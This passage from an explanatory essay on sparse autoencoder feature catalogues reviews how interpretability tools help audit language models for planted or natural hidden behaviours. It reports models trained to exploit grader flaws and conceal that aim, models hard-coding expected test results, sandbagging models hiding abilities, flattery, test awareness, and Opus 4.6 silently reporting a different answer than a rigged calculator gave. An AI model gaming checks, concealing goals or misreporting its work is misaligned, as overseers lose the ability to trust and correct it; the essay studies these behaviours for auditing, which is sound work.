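The model never pursued the objective when answering control prompts, whatever the steering strength. This is a weak check on side effects, because the model hadn't pursued it on those prompts before steering either, and a model that produced only gibberish would also pass. Wu and Che acknowledge that the steering can make answers generic, and present it as a diagnosis rather than a remedy. Subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from disruption alone.

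### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also looked for differences that nobody had planted. They trained residual dictionaries for the unaltered Mistral and Qwen on neutral web text, then ranked the latents by how much more active they were on 96 political transcripts than on 96 neutral ones. In both models, the atlas's latents covered the same subjects as the top-ranked latents, including protests, surveillance and elections.

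The residual latents differed more. Mistral's included denying protest permits in the name of public order. Qwen's included emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights.

Steering against Qwen's latents reduced its refusal rate on one set of prompts from 100 to 64 per cent. On a set about social issues, it reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 per cent. Its answers to 100 unrelated prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed.

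The case is suggestive, but there was no known answer to check it against. Wu and Che chose prompts on which Qwen started at 100 per cent, so the score could only fall. They used an automated rubric, and an incoherent answer would count as neither a refusal nor a law-and-order argument. Recipes and weather reports can't show whether the political answers still made sense. Wu and Che have also withheld the prompts, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

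Other work offers some support. Jiralerspong and Bricken found political latents in a later Qwen model when they compared it with Llama.

### What does "outside the panel" mean?

Anything the residual dictionary finds is unusual only relative to the panel. Wu and Che describe the four models in Atlas B's panel as Western-trained, and point out that the atlas might have included the same political framing if the panel had contained closer relatives of Qwen. The framing would then not have appeared as a finding, even though Qwen would be the same.

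By the same logic, a fault common to the whole panel counts as normal. If all four models flatter their users, the atlas will probably learn flattery as a shared feature, and a new model that flatters users in the same way will leave little in the residual. The auditor can still find the flattery among the shared latents, but only by thinking to look for it, and ordinary behavioural tests have the same weakness. Wu and Che suggest building a panel from models that have already passed a safety review, which would help only to the extent that the review was right.

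A finding in the residual need not be a new feature either. In the party food example, the residual (0, 3) lies along the direction for advertising, which the atlas already has. The new model was already representing advertising at that point, but the panel's code did not include it. Instead of creating a new feature, fine-tuning often changes when a model uses an old one, so such cases may be common. An auditor could look for them by comparing each residual latent's direction with the directions in the new model's fitted decoder.

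Because the code comes from the panel models, the shared latents are also limited in what they can show about the new model's response to a single prompt. If the panel models recognise a phishing request, the phishing latent is active even when the new model doesn't recognise it. Wu and Che therefore treat an active latent as evidence about the new model only when something else supports it, such as a high support score or a response to steering. Even the support score describes the fitted decoder as a whole, not what the model did with a particular request.

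### Audits with a dictionary for one model

In other tests, the auditors did not know the answer in advance, and the results for feature dictionaries are mixed. In the best known, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading system, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of researchers discovered the aim. The tools in the study included conversations with the model, searches of its training data, and sparse autoencoders.

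Human teams can play such a game only once, so later studies have used AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent solved the same puzzle in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Success depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

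A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), does not use a dictionary. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives on the model from Marks and colleagues' game, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. The descriptions can express things for which a dictionary has no latent, but they also contain invented details, and they have no fixed entries that an auditor could look up in another model.

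All three studies concern one altered model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second language model write many varied openings for the altered model to continue. Labelled latents from a sparse autoencoder made little difference overall.

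One model in the study was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts without latents and 8 of 16 with them, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating.

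Therefore, even when the right latent ranks first, someone still has to work out what it means for behaviour. That is easy for Lunaria Mousse and much harder for cheating that looks like ordinary code. Wu and Che didn't test whether a person or an agent without prior knowledge would reach the right conclusion from their atlas. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's public dictionary for the original Llama 3.3 70B, which may have no latents for what the fine-tuning added. A residual dictionary could supply those latents.

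An interpretability tool may also seem to help when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each fine-tuned to answer yes or no using a hidden rule based on up to four of the ten facts in its input. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some gave none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

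When the models gave no explanation, the agent was right 75.0 per cent of the time without tools and 74.9 per cent with labelled latents from Gemma Scope. The tracing method RelP raised this to 79.7 per cent. The latents did no better than chance at identifying which facts decided the answer. When the models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool.

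### Planted and natural behaviours

A planted behaviour may be much easier to spot than one that arises on its own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested agents on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agents had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Neither labelled sparse autoencoder latents nor descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method improved their predictions.

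Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model. In a model with a planted quirk, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself, such as the word "max". The latents show that the word is present and that the model is describing a range, but not that the word leads the model to describe a range. The study didn't allow steering, which might have revealed the connection.

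This affects how much one can conclude from the atlas test. A fictional dessert brand that no panel model has learned to promote is an extreme example of an out-of-place concept. Wu and Che's political case is closer to a natural behaviour, and the evidence in that case is weaker.

Results also vary with the behaviour being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. All three interpretability tools helped an agent find biases about race, but steering made the agent worse at finding biases about age. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes giving agents a clear advantage through such tools as an open challenge.

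### Who has access to the activations?

Attaching a model to the atlas requires its activations, which outside auditors of closed models rarely get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access as also having the activations, weights and architecture. It reports that outsiders often have only black-box access, and that developers decide how much access to allow. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making companies more restrictive.

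Rules don't clearly require developers to give auditors more access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators still get inconsistent access and have days instead of weeks to do their work. It proposes three levels of access and reserves the white-box level for special cases, such as a model with a sudden jump in capabilities.

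Short deadlines are one reason to want an existing library, since fitting a decoder to about 50,000 tokens is much quicker than training a new dictionary. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors 240 person-hours to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities, and tried sparse autoencoders only after the game had ended.

The atlas also requires less than full white-box access. For Mistral, the activations used to fit the decoder are 52,622 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 430 megabytes at two bytes per number. A developer could share a file of that size from one layer and keep the weights secret. The auditor would need more activations for the residual dictionary, and some assurance that the file came from the released model. Testing whether a latent causes a behaviour requires still more access, because someone has to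 alter the activations while the model runs.

A developer could do all of this itself, with its own earlier models as the panel. It would have full access and could use the atlas to find what the new model does differently. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they are also likely to share faults, and those faults would appear normal in the atlas.

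## Is cataloguing a good use of interpretability effort?

A feature catalogue is most useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for in a model. When they do, simpler tools usually take less effort and work better, which is a large part of why one leading interpretability team has turned away from research on sparse autoencoders. Whether a shared catalogue is worth the effort also depends on how many of its labels fit more than one model.

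The Qwen team, among the most enthusiastic supporters of dictionaries, presents latents in *Qwen-Scope* as a reusable interface for controlling, testing and improving models. The SharedSAE researchers, and Wu and Che with their reference atlas, go further and want labels that carry over from one model to the next. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that sparse autoencoders will be a "game-changer" and suspect that the field has over-invested in them, but would still use them to investigate mysterious failures.

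The most obvious benefit of a shared catalogue is that researchers can reuse labels. A catalogue also gives auditors a baseline for judging which of two differing models is unusual, and it lets researchers test general claims on more than one model. For example, a claim about number features that holds in a transformer may fail in an LSTM.

### What shared labels would save

Suppose ten models have 32 layers each, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents at every layer. Labelling every latent would take about 21 million labels (10 × 32 × 65,536) if each model had its own dictionaries, or about 2.1 million (32 × 65,536) if the models shared one dictionary per layer.

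The saving is tenfold only if every label fits all ten models. If a share *t* of one model's labels fits each of the other nine, and the rest need rewriting, each shared latent needs 1 + 9(1 − *t*) labels on average.

| Labels that transfer | Labels needed | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.1 million | 90% |
| 90% | 4.0 million | 81% |
| 50% | 11.5 million | 45% |
| 20% | 17.2 million | 18% |
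| 0% | 21.0 million | 0% |

The true rate is unknown, since SharedSAE's best results come from latents that the team chose because they already agreed between models.

Maintainers who reuse a label across models still have to find out where it fails. Labelling with a frontier model can be expensive, and scoring the labels costs even more, according to Lin and Chanin's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Neuronpedia blog, 2026). Suppose a score costs only as much as a label, and the maintainers score every label in every model. Ten separate latents, one in each of ten models, then need ten labels and ten scores, or 20 units, while one latent shared by all ten models needs one label and ten scores, or 11 units. The saving is less than twofold even if every label transfers. Scoring only a sample would cost less, but it would leave users unsure which of the other labels to trust.

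### What the dictionaries cost

McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2. The ten Gemma 3 models it covers have about 89 billion parameters in total, so its dictionaries have more than 11 times as many parameters as the models.

Storage grows quickly because an activation is far bigger than the token that produced it. At two bytes per number, an activation with 4,096 dimensions takes up about 8 kilobytes. Storing activations for a billion tokens at three sites in each of 32 layers takes about 790 terabytes.

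A shared dictionary doesn't avoid this, because researchers still have to collect every model's activations. Smith and colleagues suggest accepting somewhat worse dictionaries to reduce the initial compute. They also found that further training an existing dictionary on a little chat data worked about as well as training one on chat data from scratch. But training less is riskier for a catalogue than for other uses, because individual latents take much longer to stabilize than reconstruction quality does.

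### Are features the units in which models compute?

A catalogue is less valuable if its entries don't correspond to anything the model computes with. Suppose a model sorts pictures of red cubes, red balls, blue cubes and blue balls, and works out colour and shape separately. We could describe it by colour and shape, by the four kinds of object, or by a list of every picture. All three descriptions would account for its behaviour on those pictures, but only the first matches how the model works.

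A sparse autoencoder with *k* = 1 would tend to learn one latent for each of the four kinds of object, because it could then reconstruct the activations with a single active latent. A much larger dictionary might have latents for individual pictures. Neither would describe the model's actual method. If the model saw a green cube, it could still recognise the shape, but you couldn't predict that from a catalogue of the four kinds.

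Researchers have confidently identified the true units of computation only in toy networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. Language models have no known set of true features to check a dictionary against, so some teams use artificial data whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered most of the features in a much smaller artificial test, so the recovery rate depends heavily on how researchers construct the data. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a language model has a single true set of concepts.

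One reply is that a list of cases is useful even if the model doesn't compute with those cases. Software testers sort inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then try a few from each. If a model treats all red cubes alike, a tester can check four kinds of object instead of thousands of pictures. This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries, but it weakens the comparison with anatomy. If entries are only cases, two models with matching entries draw the same distinction but may not have the same parts.

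### Simple probes often work better

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues compared how well probes and latents detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested on other datasets with different jailbreaks. They expected a classifier built from a few latents to generalise better, because a probe with thousands of weights has more opportunity to fit quirks of the training data.

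Instead, the linear probe did better on the new data, where it had a 99.9 per cent chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. About 20 together could, but they did worse than the probe on the new data. Further training the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes fitted to the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new data than probes fitted to the original activations, so the dictionary had apparently discarded some relevant information.

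This was only one concept, and perhaps an unusually vague one. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Latents occasionally did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was fooled several times by promising results for latents that disappeared once it found a strong baseline. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

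However, a dictionary can reveal something nobody was looking for, while a probe can only find what its labelled examples contain. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They fixed the data, which probably helped the probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods, so the advantage of latents here may be mostly convenience.

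The question-mark case suggests one way to reuse a dictionary without matching any features. Smith and colleagues point out that, because the flaw was in the data, researchers could use one model's dictionary to find similar flaws in data intended for a larger model that has no dictionary.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

These results contributed to the team's decision to deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a wider shift away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. They came to regret this because better reconstruction didn't show what the dictionaries were useful for.

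*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for a shift to proxy tasks, measurable tests that stand in for a real goal, such as extracting a hidden objective from a model. By this standard, it rates sparse autoencoders as powerful for open-ended discovery but not useful enough to justify the effort the field has put into them. It also reports that autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary steering directions at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

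Much of the research on matching features across models would also do badly by this standard because it reports correlations or variance explained. Wu and Che's audit of planted objectives is an exception, although it used an easy proxy.

The same team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that month. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities and says the team still hopes the suite will be useful to the community. A team can publish a tool it no longer prioritizes, but people who build on these dictionaries can't count on a successor for the next Gemma model.

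One reader objected that this way of choosing projects discourages the most important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* anticipates this objection and concedes that it might be right. It accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that too many already do. Members of the team disagree about the right balance.

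The comparison with Darwin only weakly supports cataloguing. Darwin used collections that other naturalists had built without knowing what theory would explain them. Those specimens stayed the same when someone re-examined them, but many latents disappear when researchers retrain a dictionary, and a catalogue of unstable entries would be a poor foundation for a later theory.

### Old models and closed models

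Researchers who start a new catalogue for each model release will lag behind the newest models. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, and Gemma Scope 2, which provides dictionaries for it, followed in December. By June 2026, Chanin was making dictionaries for Gemma 4.

Supporters of shared dictionaries reply that only the first set of models needs the full effort. SharedSAE can attach a new model in under an hour, though this has been shown only for small models, and many dictionaries still work after a model is fine-tuned. But a frozen catalogue also goes out of date, because it can't gain entries.

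The newest and most capable models are often closed, so outsiders can't catalogue their features. Developers can build private catalogues, but a public one has to rely on open models, and its findings may not carry over to closed ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cautions that very small models such as GPT-2 Small may have quirks that don't generalise. Much of the evidence on feature stability and matching comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

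### What Qwen-Scope can do

Qwen-Scope offers some of the best evidence that dictionaries have practical uses, and several of its tests include alternatives.

| Use | With latents | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting toxic English text | F1 score above 0.90 | – |
| Estimating how repetitive a benchmark is | Rank correlation of 0.85 with a direct measure | The direct measure requires testing many models |
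| Choosing safety training examples | 77.75% accuracy | 72.00% with untargeted synthetic examples, 71.75% with real ones only |
| Preventing unwanted Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.22% of answers | 0.81% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.53% with the best alternative |
| Preventing unwanted Chinese, Qwen3 8B | 0.66% of answers | 0.96% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.70% with the best alternatives |

The toxicity detector flags a text if any of a few chosen latents is active. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, is good for such a simple rule. But the relevant comparison is with a linear probe trained on the same 4,000 examples, and the score alone doesn't show that the latents would do better.

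*Qwen-Scope* judges whether a benchmark is repetitive by measuring how quickly new questions stop activating new latents. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure agreed well with how few questions were needed to rank 26 model checkpoints. A developer could use the measure to shorten a benchmark without running every model on it.

For the safety examples, the team looked for safety-related latents that the training data never activated. A language model wrote new examples from the labels of those latents, and the team kept the examples that activated them. With 4,000 real and 4,000 targeted examples, accuracy was close to the 78.75 per cent reached with 120,000 real examples. The gain over the other mixtures came entirely from fewer refusals of harmless requests (20.5 per cent, against 36.0 and 34.5). Attacks succeeded slightly more often than with the other mixtures (24 per cent, against 20 and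 22).

The team reduced unwanted Chinese by penalising the Chinese latents during fine-tuning. This worked much better than the alternatives in the small model but only slightly better in the larger one.

Latents also helped reduce endless repetition, a fault so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning produces few examples to correct. The team used them to steer one answer in each group into repeating itself, so that training could penalise it. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested, with mixed effects on other abilities. The same latents are active when a user asks the model to repeat something, so the team couldn't simply suppress them, and a catalogue that labelled them "endless repetition" would have been misleading.

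All these applications use a single model's dictionary, and most select latents by comparing examples, without labels. They are therefore good evidence that dictionaries are worth making, but they provide little evidence on whether to align them across models. The safety examples come closest to supporting a catalogue, because they depend on descriptions that someone could in principle reuse.

### Descriptions without a fixed list

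Natural-language autoencoders avoid the problem of choosing catalogue entries by having one copy of a model describe an activation in words. Training rewards descriptions from which a second copy can rebuild the activation accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. They first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

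An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker early on. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask a supervised tool.

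The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. A sparse autoencoder needs little more than a matrix multiplication for each activation, so it is much more practical for monitoring large amounts of text.

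Descriptions also can't replace a catalogue for comparing models, because they have no fixed entries. If one model's description mentions a Russian speaker and another's mentions someone writing in a second language, a reader has to decide whether the two models represent the same thing. The descriptions don't show how a model combines features or what algorithm it uses, either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both kinds of tool in one investigation. A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A map of how latents influenced the output supported this, because a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

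Natural-language autoencoders might also help fill a catalogue. Lin and Chanin gave one the decoder directions of latents in place of activations, and it produced reasonable labels for some of the latents. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also generates explanations from decoder directions. Labelling latents this way could cost less than asking a frontier model to study examples, and the labels wouldn't depend on the choice of examples. If several models share a dictionary, a describer for just one of them might be enough to propose labels for all of them.

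Such labels would still need checking against the texts that activate each latent. Lin and Chanin tried to score existing labels by turning them back into directions, and the scores were almost always bad. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations are more reliable about themes than about details. For a passage on Korean history, their tool correctly identified the subject but named a historical source that does not appear in the passage.
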